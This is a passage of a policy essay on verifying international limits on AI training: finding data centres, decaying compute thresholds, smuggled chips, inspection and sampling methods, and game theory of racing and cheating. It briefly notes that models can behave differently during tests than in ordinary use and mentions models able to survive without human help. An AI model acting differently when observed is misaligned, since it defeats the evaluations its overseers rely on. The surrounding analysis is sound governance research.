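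This makes the end of American and Taiwanese dominance look further off than Ansari feared. But 880,000 H100-equivalents is a small number only compared with Nvidia's. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, together they would perform 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in a little over three days. Whether anyone could train a dangerous model depends on the absolute number of chips, even though Huawei's market share matters for who wins a race.

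The largest AI data centers have more power capacity than the city of San Diego uses on average, which is about 800 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824. A Microsoft site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

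### What outsiders can see

Epoch finds these places through company announcements, news reports and social media, then studies satellite images and building permits. If researchers know which chips a site has and how many, they can calculate its power use. Otherwise they estimate it from the visible cooling equipment. Epoch says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time, so the true figure for New Carlisle is probably between about 740 and 1,450 megawatts.

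The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) relies partly on satellite images to describe a 170-megawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If a private organisation can do this with public information, an intelligence agency can presumably do better.

Smaller sites are much harder to find and count. Epoch mostly looks for data centres that will reach about 100 megawatts, though it uses a lower limit outside the United States. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch estimates that its data covered only 26% of the world's AI compute at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million H100-equivalents out of 20.2 million. Most of the rest is probably in ordinary commercial buildings that nobody has tried to hide. Epoch looked for the biggest sites first and doubts that it has missed many of the larger ones.

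But a developer doesn't need one of the biggest sites to cross the thresholds in current laws. Ten thousand H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days. They would need about 8 megawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2, or about 21 megawatts at that of Horinger, both far below the size that Epoch looks for. The claim that nobody can hide frontier training is therefore convincing for the record-breaking runs of 2026, but much less convincing for a slow run of 10²⁶ operations.

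Finding a building and counting its chips shows what somebody could train there, but not who is using the chips or for what. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes this point about systems that customers use remotely. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which its competitor SpaceXAI owns. According to Epoch, much of the world's AI compute isn't used by the leading developers. Chinese totals are especially doubtful. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as lower bounds because information about China's computing infrastructure is so limited, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless sellers have to check who their customers are.

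### How a threshold decays

A compute threshold works only while the dangerous ability takes more compute than the threshold allows, and that changes as developers find better methods.

If a model takes C operations to train today and training becomes g times more efficient each year, a model with the same ability will take C/gᵗ operations to train after t years. The table starts from 10²⁶ operations, which would take 1,000 H100 chips nearly eight years. The last column is for 16 chips, the largest cluster that could go undeclared under the draft halt treaty by Scher and colleagues.

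| Yearly gain (g) | Compute after one year | Compute after three years | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 107 days | 18 years |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 13 days | 2.3 years |
| 16 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²² | 17 hours | 44 days |

The times are calculated as if the model fit on the chips and the chips worked as efficiently as they would in a large cluster, so the last column understates how long a small developer would need.

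These rates are very uncertain. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, reports estimates from 3 to 60 a year, drawn from Ho and colleagues (2024), Scher (2025) and Ho (2026). Scher and colleagues used a figure of about 3 in designing their treaty. The rates of 6 and 16 in the table are illustrative points within Barnett's range, not separate measurements. At a rate of 60, the original 10²⁶ operations would shrink to 4.6 × 10²⁰ in three years, which a single chip could perform in about two weeks. I would be cautious about any forecast for the third year, since even the rates of 3 and 16 give results that differ by a factor of 150.

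Part of the spread may come from what researchers count. A small model trained on a larger model's answers looks cheap if they leave out the cost of the larger one. Developers can also improve a finished model with further training, which typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to research that Ansari cites. A rule that counts only the first training run will miss this further training.

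Regulators could lower the threshold every year to keep catching the same abilities. If the compute needed for those abilities falls by a factor of 3 each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall in three years to roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At a factor of 16, it would have to fall to a level where, as Puri warns in work that Ansari discusses, the rule would disrupt a lot of harmless academic and business research. But the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months, so Erben and colleagues want the EU to raise its threshold tenfold. Both recommendations make sense, because a fixed threshold gradually becomes too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch the abilities that worried people when they chose it.

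### What open-weight models change

Better methods let a second developer train a model with the same abilities more cheaply. After an open-weight release, the second developer doesn't have to train one at all. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

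Nobody can recall or repair the copies of a released model, and Barnett points out that even an unreleased model is hard to delete. Training normally leaves copies on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

How soon open copies appear depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it claimed could rival leading closed models at a fraction of the cost. Ansari cites an assessment by Cheung that Chinese models had become competitive within months of leading American releases. Although this assessment compares countries rather than open and closed models, together with R1 it suggests a lag of months. The lag that matters here is in dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen, and it may differ from the lag on benchmarks.

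Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights may make people less safe if they have no supervised alternative. He expects some users to turn to informal channels, some to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others to choose providers outside Western rules. In each case, activity would move to places where regulators see less of it.

Gomes also makes an argument about fairness. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. A government without such chips can't train a frontier model, but it can download a smaller open one and adapt it to its own language and laws. He adds that closed models can be tampered with too, as researchers showed when they removed one model's safeguards through the customisation service its developer sold.

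Gomes's evidence for displacement is indirect. It includes smuggling after the American chip controls and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees used prohibited public AI tools. Neither shows what happens when a developer keeps a dangerous model's weights private. An employee barred from one chatbot can easily find another, but someone who wants a model that only one company has must steal it or wait for a rival to catch up. Gomes is more persuasive about a country that restricts models on its own while equally capable ones remain available elsewhere.

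He would prefer wide distribution of weights with safeguards built into the chips, but those safeguards mostly don't exist yet. He also thinks monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more activity visible. Barnett also recommends cloud access, but because it keeps chips in a few large buildings.

### Training across several sites

Developers normally train a frontier model on chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Links between cities are slower, so the chips spend more time waiting. Newer methods let each site work longer before sharing results, but the sites' versions of the model then diverge, and combining them can reduce quality. Each site also needs enough memory for its part of the work.

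Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using computers on different continents, according to research by Kryś and colleagues that Ansari cites. The largest open-weight models are dozens of times that size. Kryś and colleagues think it is unclear how far training spread across distant sites can keep up with the most advanced models. Large developers also publish research on this kind of training, and they have an ordinary reason to, since one site may not have enough electricity.

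Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 29,000 H100 chips, or some 1,800 clusters of 16. Buying, powering and maintaining them all unnoticed would be difficult. But after three years, 67 of these clusters would be enough if training became three times more efficient each year, and nine would be enough if it became six times more efficient each year. Multi-site training is therefore a moderate problem that becomes serious when combined with better methods.

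Governments could respond by limiting the memory or size of undeclared clusters. Barnett accepts that lower limits would make monitoring more intrusive, since they would cover many more owners.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Belfield's 2024 judgement that smuggling was fairly small is therefore out of date.

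Epoch's researchers combined two estimates. For the first, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave about 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, though some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates.

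The weakest figure is the share of smuggling that is detected. The researchers used a range of 10% to 80%, with a central value of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Many of the smuggling allegations are also unproven. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Fortune (2026) described a growing list of such cases in May.

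Trade records give some independent evidence of chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Differences in bookkeeping might explain part of the gap, but Epoch thinks the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Five per cent of the smuggled chips in Epoch's central estimate, or 33,000 H100-equivalents, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three months. This counts against export controls, but it is weaker evidence against a treaty that China had joined, because selling these chips isn't illegal in China and the authorities there have little reason to look for them. Under a treaty they would at least have promised to look. The smuggled chips would still be a problem because, as Barnett notes, they may be missing from the financial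 and supply records that investigators would normally follow.

### Running models instead of training them

A threshold for training compute doesn't count the compute used to run a finished model, and this compute is becoming more important. Some models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer. A company can also run thousands of copies of a model as research assistants, and these copies may discover better training methods without a large new training run.

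Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Developers with more customers probably spend a growing share of their compute on running models, but these figures don't prove it, because they measure what the hardware could do, not how companies divide it between training and running models.

A large data centre is weaker evidence of a large training run when the same building can serve customers in the morning and train a model at night. But if a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute, regulators have an advantage, because only the owners of large clusters can use it that way and governments can find those clusters.

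### The closing window

Barnett published *The Closing Window* in August 2026. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published the draft halt treaty he uses as his model. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to, not whether they should restrain it now.

He describes 15 ways they could lose that ability and grades how easily they could recover from each. He considers four reversible, including states' refusal to accept inspection and the political influence of AI companies. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to unknown owners and progress in multi-site training. Five are almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, entirely new kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive without human help. The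 grades are his own judgement, but the pattern makes sense, because a government that refuses inspection can later accept it, while a published training method remains known.

These losses also make one another worse. If a new method lets small clusters train better models, every missing chip matters more. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch the chips that could run it, and there are far more of those than there are clusters that could train it.

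Barnett thinks nobody will be able to identify the point of no return in advance. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before they train it. He therefore wants governments to start early by tracing existing chips, keeping chipmaking equipment in few countries, steering small buyers towards cloud services, and making developers report their models' abilities.

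The problem with this argument is that it would support acting early in any year, since no evidence could show that waiting was still safe. Barnett can answer that these steps are much less burdensome than a halt and would be useful for milder policies too. That is a good answer for the United States, which has most of the chips, but a weaker one for Brazil or Kenya, where a policy of renting chips from American companies would increase the dependence that Gomes describes. Barnett also says that his measures matter less for governments content to rely on legal liability or companies' own safety reports.

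### The first system and its copies

Governments have a reasonable chance of finding the developer of the first system at a new level of ability. It will probably need close to a record amount of compute. The few organisations with that much are publicly known, and satellites can see their largest sites. A secret military project or a sudden improvement in methods could be exceptions. METR's finding that something other than compute growth sped up progress at Anthropic makes the second harder to dismiss, although that happened at a company everyone was already watching.

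Later copies would be harder to detect than the first system, because training becomes more efficient over time. Suppose the first system takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and governments can't reliably find training runs below 10²⁴, which 1,000 H100 chips can perform in a month. Efficiency must then improve 100-fold before somebody can train an equal system unnoticed. That takes about 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold each year, 2.6 years at sixfold and 1.7 years at sixteenfold. Limits on research might lengthen the delay. If the developer or a thief publishes the weights, others can copy the system immediately.

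Controlling the first system would therefore give governments time to prepare defences or to decide that nobody should build the system. A rule that tried to suppress every later copy would need far more surveillance and would probably still fail.

Better evidence could settle much of this dispute. Governments could try to match the chips that manufacturers have sold with the chips that inspectors can locate. They would need to account for nearly all of them, because 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in two weeks if somebody gathered them in one place. Researchers could measure each year how much compute a model needs to reach the same dangerous ability, including the compute used to train any larger model it learned from. This would show whether 3 or 16 is closer to the truth. Independent evaluators could give open-weight models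 the tests that closed models have already passed and record how much later the open-weight models pass them.

We won't know whether training can be split across many sites until someone demonstrates it near frontier scale or several serious attempts fail. The claim about hidden data centres is the easiest to test. A government could leave a few sites of different sizes off its public records and give outside analysts a year to find them. If the analysts found the 100-megawatt sites but missed the 20-megawatt ones, negotiators would know roughly how small a training run they could hope to control.

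## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

An inspector who finds a data centre knows what its owner could train there, but not what the owner is training. The most direct way to find out is to look at the code, data and weights. But an inspector from a rival state could copy the weights and so have the model, or learn from the code how to build the next one. Some data centres also do military work. The inspector therefore has to be able to detect a breach without learning enough to steal anything useful.

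Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, explain in detail how states might manage this. Their study is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It draws on interviews with 18 experts and had not been formally peer reviewed. They divide the inspector's job into four checks:

- The declared work is what the owner claims it is.
- The declared work follows the rules.
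- The declared data centres do no other large-scale work.
- There are no large undeclared data centres or collections of chips.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the kind of breach least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of breaches at declared sites but find only 20% of secret sites. A sensible cheat would build a secret site and face a 20% chance of being caught.

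Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks by itself, but the layers also support one another. For example, a government that tampered with its chips would need engineers to do it, and one of them might reveal the tampering.

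### Letting out an answer but not the model

The main proposal for protecting secrets is a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and runs the computers, so it can trust the results. The inspected side controls the room around them, so it can ensure that only the agreed result leaves. The inspected side brings in its model and training records, the inspectors run their tests, and the result may be a single "pass" or "fail". Guards would search people for storage devices as they left, and the room might need metal shielding to block radio signals.

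A channel that carries only one word a day should protect model weights very well, because a terabyte of data could not practically be sent through it. It protects research ideas less well, since a valuable training method might fit in a paragraph. The risk grows if human inspectors see intermediate results and design new tests as they go. AI inspectors could do the same work and then have their memories wiped, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

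Baker and colleagues list trusted clusters among the things that still need to be built. A related technique, Confidential Computing, uses features inside a chip to run an agreed program on data that neither side can read. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The partners in that pilot were willing, and it is much harder to hide data from a rival government that owns the building housing the chips.

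### Declarations and chip counts

Verification would start with owners declaring where their large clusters are and what they use them for. The locations are less sensitive than the uses, because an address doesn't help a rival build a model, though it could help an enemy choose targets. Inspectors could compare the declarations with other evidence, but owners can leave things out of them.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types and power use for billing, but Ansari points out that American, European and British rules have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Governments may also refuse to declare chips at military sites. Barnett warns that this would be a problem even if no violations occurred there, because a rival would have no way of knowing.

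A chip register would follow each chip from the factory to its destruction, and inspectors would visit a random sample to check that the chips were in their recorded locations. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think states could already track new chips well enough because so few factories make them. Older chips are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for, and knowing a chip's owner doesn't always reveal its location.

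Paperwork can also be false. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping documents that hid where the chips were going.

A more reliable method would be to send a chip a coded question and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. He thinks the software version needs some engineering but no fundamental research. This method would show where a chip is but not what it is computing, and a smuggled chip that nobody had registered would never receive the question.

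### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors in a data centre can use existing technology to count the chips, check seals and cameras, look for hidden rooms and confirm that a machine is switched off. But they can't tell by looking at a rack of chips whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that inspectors with constant access, cameras and measuring equipment could prevent breaches at declared sites. As a last resort, somebody could cut the power to the whole building. Barnett suggests that states could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be strong evidence of compliance, but the owners would lose the use of their chips. A complete stop is therefore easier to check than a rule that permits only some training.

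No agreement yet lets American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI data centres. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use, but he cites a study that found that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and continuous checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

### Watching what the chips compute

Inspectors could check the work itself by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer would save copies of the weights at intervals and record which data it used between them. Inspectors would pick an interval at random, start from the earlier copy, repeat the training in a trusted cluster and check whether the result approximately matched the later copy. They would never have to see the weights. A developer might still fake some of the records, and researchers haven't yet found a complete defence against this.

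Repeating the declared work can't reveal work the owner left out, but inspectors could look for it with power meters and other sensors. If the declared training should have taken six days but the chips ran at full power for ten, the owner would have to explain the other four. Inspectors could also attach devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips.

Either side might suspect that the other's sensors were spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple design and take apart a random sample of the devices. The devices could fit existing chips, but the best data recorders would require changes to hardware very close to the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording at the connection between the data centre and the outside world instead. Inspectors would still have to compare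 the raw recordings with what the owner declared.

Features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, since a chip could sign a record of every job it ran. But the inspected state would own the chips and might have made them, and similar security features have failed before. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student with a laptop, broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024. A hardware flaw might force states to replace the chips, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

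The methods that work from outside the chip also have a margin of error. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips running for months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The draft halt treaty bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which 1% of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre could perform in a month. A power meter might not detect that, so low limits are hard to check even at a known site.

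### Which hardware tools are ready

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, sorts 20 mechanisms by what they do. Monitoring mechanisms show how owners are using chips, verification mechanisms test whether the owners' claims are true, and enforcement mechanisms restrict or punish breaches. He calls a mechanism deployable if a production system or working prototype exists, and near-term if it needs engineering but no fundamental research. The rest either need research or are speculative, meaning nobody has a clear plan for building them. Some mechanisms have versions at different stages.

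| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Cloud records, recognising AI training, power meters, trade data | Physical inspection | Cutting off cloud customers, export controls, licences based on reports |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, chip location by software, chip register | Remote checks using existing chip security | External limits on networks, wider control of chipmaking |
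| Needs research | Secure counting of operations inside chips | Proof of training, signed records of work, secure processors that monitor AI chips | Off switches, remote disabling, licences built into chips |
| Speculative | None | Joint cryptographic approval of each training run by several governments | Network limits inside chips |

He rates only one of the six verification mechanisms, physical inspection, as deployable. Most other deployable tools help a government supervise companies on its own territory, and they often depend on the owner's cooperation. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. Nor has anyone published how often other computing would be mistaken for AI training under power monitoring alone.

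The ratings are Ansari's own, based on public research, so secret government work may be further ahead. He also thinks the chips don't have to be impossible to tamper with. A government laboratory could open and alter a few chips but probably not thousands, so it may be enough if tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find. Looking for these marks wouldn't help against a flaw built into every chip at the factory.

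### How many records to check

Inspectors can examine a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a breach shows in a share p of the records and inspectors examine n of them, the chance that they miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a breach shows in 1% of records, inspectors who examine 300 have about a 5% chance of missing it (0.99³⁰⁰).

| Share of records that show the breach | Chance that 300 checks miss it | Checks needed for a 5% chance of missing it |
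|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost none | 29 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 74% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | About 30,000 |

The number of records inspectors need to sample barely depends on the total, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. Inspectors could check 300 records out of a million and leave 99.97% unseen, which makes sampling attractive to an owner with secrets.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise the breach whenever they see it. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance of missing the 1% breach rises from 5% to 22%. The owner also mustn't be able to change a record after the inspectors choose it. The owner could hand over a digital fingerprint of every record in advance, which would let inspectors detect any later change without revealing the record's contents.

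Sampling cannot detect a breach at an undeclared site. None of the records from declared sites will show it, so p is zero and the chance of missing the breach is 100%, even if the sample includes every declared record.

Inspectors could instead visit a random sample of buildings, but they would need a list that included the secret site. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-metre container and use about as much electricity as a mid-sized business. If the site were one of a million such buildings, 300 random visits would have a 0.03% chance of finding it. Inspectors would need a tip or other evidence to narrow the search.

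### Testing what a model can do

Under a limit on compute, inspectors can calculate from outside the most operations a site could have performed, whatever its owner claims. To do this, they need to know how many chips the site has, how fast the chips can work and how long they were on.

A limit on capability concerns everything a model could do with any instructions, tools or further training. A model that designs a working cyberattack during a test has that ability, but a failure shows only that it couldn't do so with the methods the testers tried. Tests also cover only the abilities that testers choose to examine, so a model that shows no dangerous ability in biology may still have one in chemistry. Models can behave differently during tests than in ordinary use.

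The developer may also cheat. Baker and colleagues note that a company might recognise an inspector's questions or internet address and fake the results. Testing a public product would also miss models that the company uses only internally. Inspectors would have to confirm that the weights they tested were the ones the company was running, which brings back the problem of monitoring the chips.

A developer that sees the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them, but one that doesn't may fear that the questions are designed to extract its secrets. A trusted computing cluster that releases only a pass or fail result would help with both problems, but it wouldn't fix gaps in the test itself.

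Companies and public institutes already test models for dangerous abilities, and the results help them decide which safeguards a model needs. Under a treaty, it is much easier to prove a breach with these results than to prove compliance. A compute limit is easier to check, but it becomes a less accurate measure of danger as training methods improve. Negotiators may therefore have to choose between a limit on compute, which they can verify, and a limit on dangerous abilities, which is what they want.

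### Staff reports and national intelligence

Staff can reveal things that no sensor would pick up, including an undeclared site. The public list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 has 287 names, and the list for Google's Gemini has 1,254. If each person who knew about a breach independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 94% for a group of 287 and about 18% for a secret team of 20.

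Real people don't decide independently, and a government can frighten or watch all of them at once. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, anonymous reports and financial rewards. Interviews could also expose false stories, and limiting them to agreed questions would protect trade secrets. Neither whistleblowing nor interviewing needs new technology, and the governments that signed the Paris Call have promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. But a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to American inspectors would take a far greater risk than an employee who complained to a regulator at home.

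AI may also make reports from staff less useful. If AI agents do more of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project. Developers could train the agents to report breaches, but a dishonest developer could remove that training.

Intelligence agencies already intercept communications, recruit informants and break into computers, and they don't need the target state's permission. They could look for violations at declared and undeclared sites. However, an agency may be unable to show its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries would have to take its word. Smaller states might have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

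### The time needed and the time available

If work on security features inside chips began in January 2027, they would become common enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, based on development times that Ansari cites. He thinks chipmaking might stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such features until about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. The faster schedule would barely meet the pessimistic date, and the slower one would miss it by more than two years.

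Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites, which they think inspectors and existing equipment could be enough to control. They worry more about hidden sites, which new chip features wouldn't reveal if the sites contained only old chips. Baker and colleagues say whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but they think that until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the technical layers. Barnett doubts that anyone can know the deadline in advance.

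If Jerome Glenn is right that AI could be improving itself within two to five years, even the faster schedule for new chips would probably be too slow. An agreement reached in that time would have to rely mostly on inspectors, power meters, sampling, staff and intelligence gathering. Research funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of monitoring devices, enough to buy about 137 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

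Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, followed by serious attempts to break the equipment, before anyone mass-produces it. Tests among allies can't show whether rivals would trust the results. In a convincing trial, the United States and China would each open one data centre with thousands of chips, since a method that works on eight chips may fail at that scale. The host would secretly run forbidden jobs of different sizes, and the visitors would try to find them using only the agreed measurements. The host would also hide a marked file among its data, and the visitors would try to extract it. Both countries' intelligence agencies would then try to defeat the equipment.

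The trial would also have to measure false alarms. If a method wrongly flagged a compliant site in 1% of monthly checks, 200 compliant sites would produce about 24 false alarms a year, and each one could become a diplomatic crisis. The two governments would need an agreed way to investigate them without exposing all of a site's secrets. They could run the trial before accepting any limit on AI, so it should be easier to arrange than a treaty.

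## Would rival states join an agreement and keep to it?

A government may not want an agreement even if it can check that others are keeping to it. The United States and China could hold the trial described above, find that inspectors caught every forbidden job, and still prefer to race. Their choice depends mostly on how much each expects to gain by winning and how dangerous each thinks the race is.

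### When racing is the best choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a simple game in which two equal countries each choose either a careful pace or a fast one that neglects safety. One country will develop AGI first and gain more than the other. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a fast country is likely to beat a careful one. If either country goes fast, both suffer the same loss, which represents harm from accidents, misuse or war.

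The numbers in the following example are invented. First place is worth 10 and second place is worth 2, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a fast one. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| United States | China | Payoffs if a race costs each side 1 | Payoffs if a race costs each side 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Fast | Careful | 7.4, 2.6 | 4.4, −0.4 |
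| Careful | Fast | 2.6, 7.4 | −0.4, 4.4 |
| Fast | Fast | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |

When a race lowers each country's payoff by 1, the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by going fast whatever China does. It gets 7.4 instead of 6 if China is careful, and 5 instead of 2.6 if China is fast. China faces the same payoffs, so both go fast and get 5, although both would get 6 if both were careful.

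If a race lowers each country's payoff by 4, neither gains by breaking away from a careful rival, because it would get 4.4 instead of 6. But if one goes fast, the other still does better by going fast too. Both careful and both fast are therefore stable outcomes, and each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Breaking away from a careful rival stops being worthwhile once the loss from a race exceeds 2.4. Speeding up alone gains a country 2.4 before that loss, because its chance of being first rises by 30 percentage points and first place is worth 8 more than second.

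Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the second situation a trust dilemma and think it describes superintelligence better. They argue that if the technology would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it would also risk war between great powers and loss of control. This is encouraging for diplomats, because they would be reassuring governments that already want restraint. But each government would have to believe in the danger and know that the other did too.

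In this game a country never helps itself by holding back alone, because it pays the full cost as soon as its rival races. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, drop that assumption. In their model, catastrophe has a 15% chance of following if the winner raced and no chance if the winner paused. For two level rivals in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give two turning points:

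- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both countries race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face the trust problem.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If it is less certain who will win, the turning points fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the outcome. But a pausing country can still win in this model, so "pause" means something closer to careful development than to a halt.

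The country that is behind has more to gain from cutting corners. The leader may therefore be ready to pause while its rival is still tempted to race. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so in this respect China might be harder to persuade. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players in a race game turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. In that game, the unsafe move always gives a higher payoff in a single round, and playing safe together gives a higher payoff overall only once the maximum risk to a player passes about 13%.

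Real governments may not fit the model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence and that American policy could provoke it into a race. They also point out that governments can't count AI the way they count missiles, so two of them could each think they were stronger and go to war.

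Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, and cite experts' statements, opinion polls and the AI safety summits. These sources are weak evidence about the two governments that matter most. The polls mainly cover Americans, and Trump has revoked the order on AI safety that the team gives as an example of political action. Two members of the team work with the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban on superintelligence.

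Governments can also change their minds over time. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, in which each country can punish a fast rival by speeding up too. The threat works better while AGI seems distant. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, the countries can expect 20 rounds on average, but at 50% they can expect only two, and a punishment that starts in the next round may come too late. This is a reason to negotiate early. But the threat works only if careful development benefits countries more in the meantime than racing does, and investors in AI don't seem to think it does.

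### When cheating pays

A government that has joined an agreement can still cheat. In the simplest calculation, it keeps to the agreement if its gain from cheating is less than the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secret project is worth 100 to a government, and that it would lose 250 in trade, chips and allies if caught.

| Chance of detection | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? | Loss needed to deter cheating |
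|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | No | More than 167 |
| 40% | 100 | Break-even | More than 250 |
| 20% | 50 | Yes | More than 500 |
| 10% | 25 | Yes | More than 1,000 |

If the chance of detection falls from 60% to 20%, a state that cheats can expect to gain 50 instead of losing 50. The other members could deter cheating again by doubling the penalty to just over 500, but they may not have that much trade to withhold.

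The risk of being caught also depends on how long the project takes. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a secret site each year, they have a 49% chance of finding it within three years but only an 11% chance within six months. A government that thinks it is one short training run from success therefore has much less to fear than one starting from nothing.

Other members also have to punish the cheating they find. If they punish only half the cheats they catch, a 60% chance of detection deters no better than a 30% chance with certain punishment, and cheating becomes worthwhile again. Sanctions cost the countries that impose them, so those countries are likely to hesitate. Finke assumes that great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. But a government that expects superhuman AI to make it dominant has much less reason to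 protect its reputation than one that expects to need trading partners for decades.

Fear of the technology can make up for weak detection. If the government thinks its secret project has a 15% chance of causing a disaster that would mean a loss of 400, the project's value to it falls from 100 to 40. A 20% chance of detection is then enough to deter it, because the expected loss from being caught is 50.

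### Six precedents

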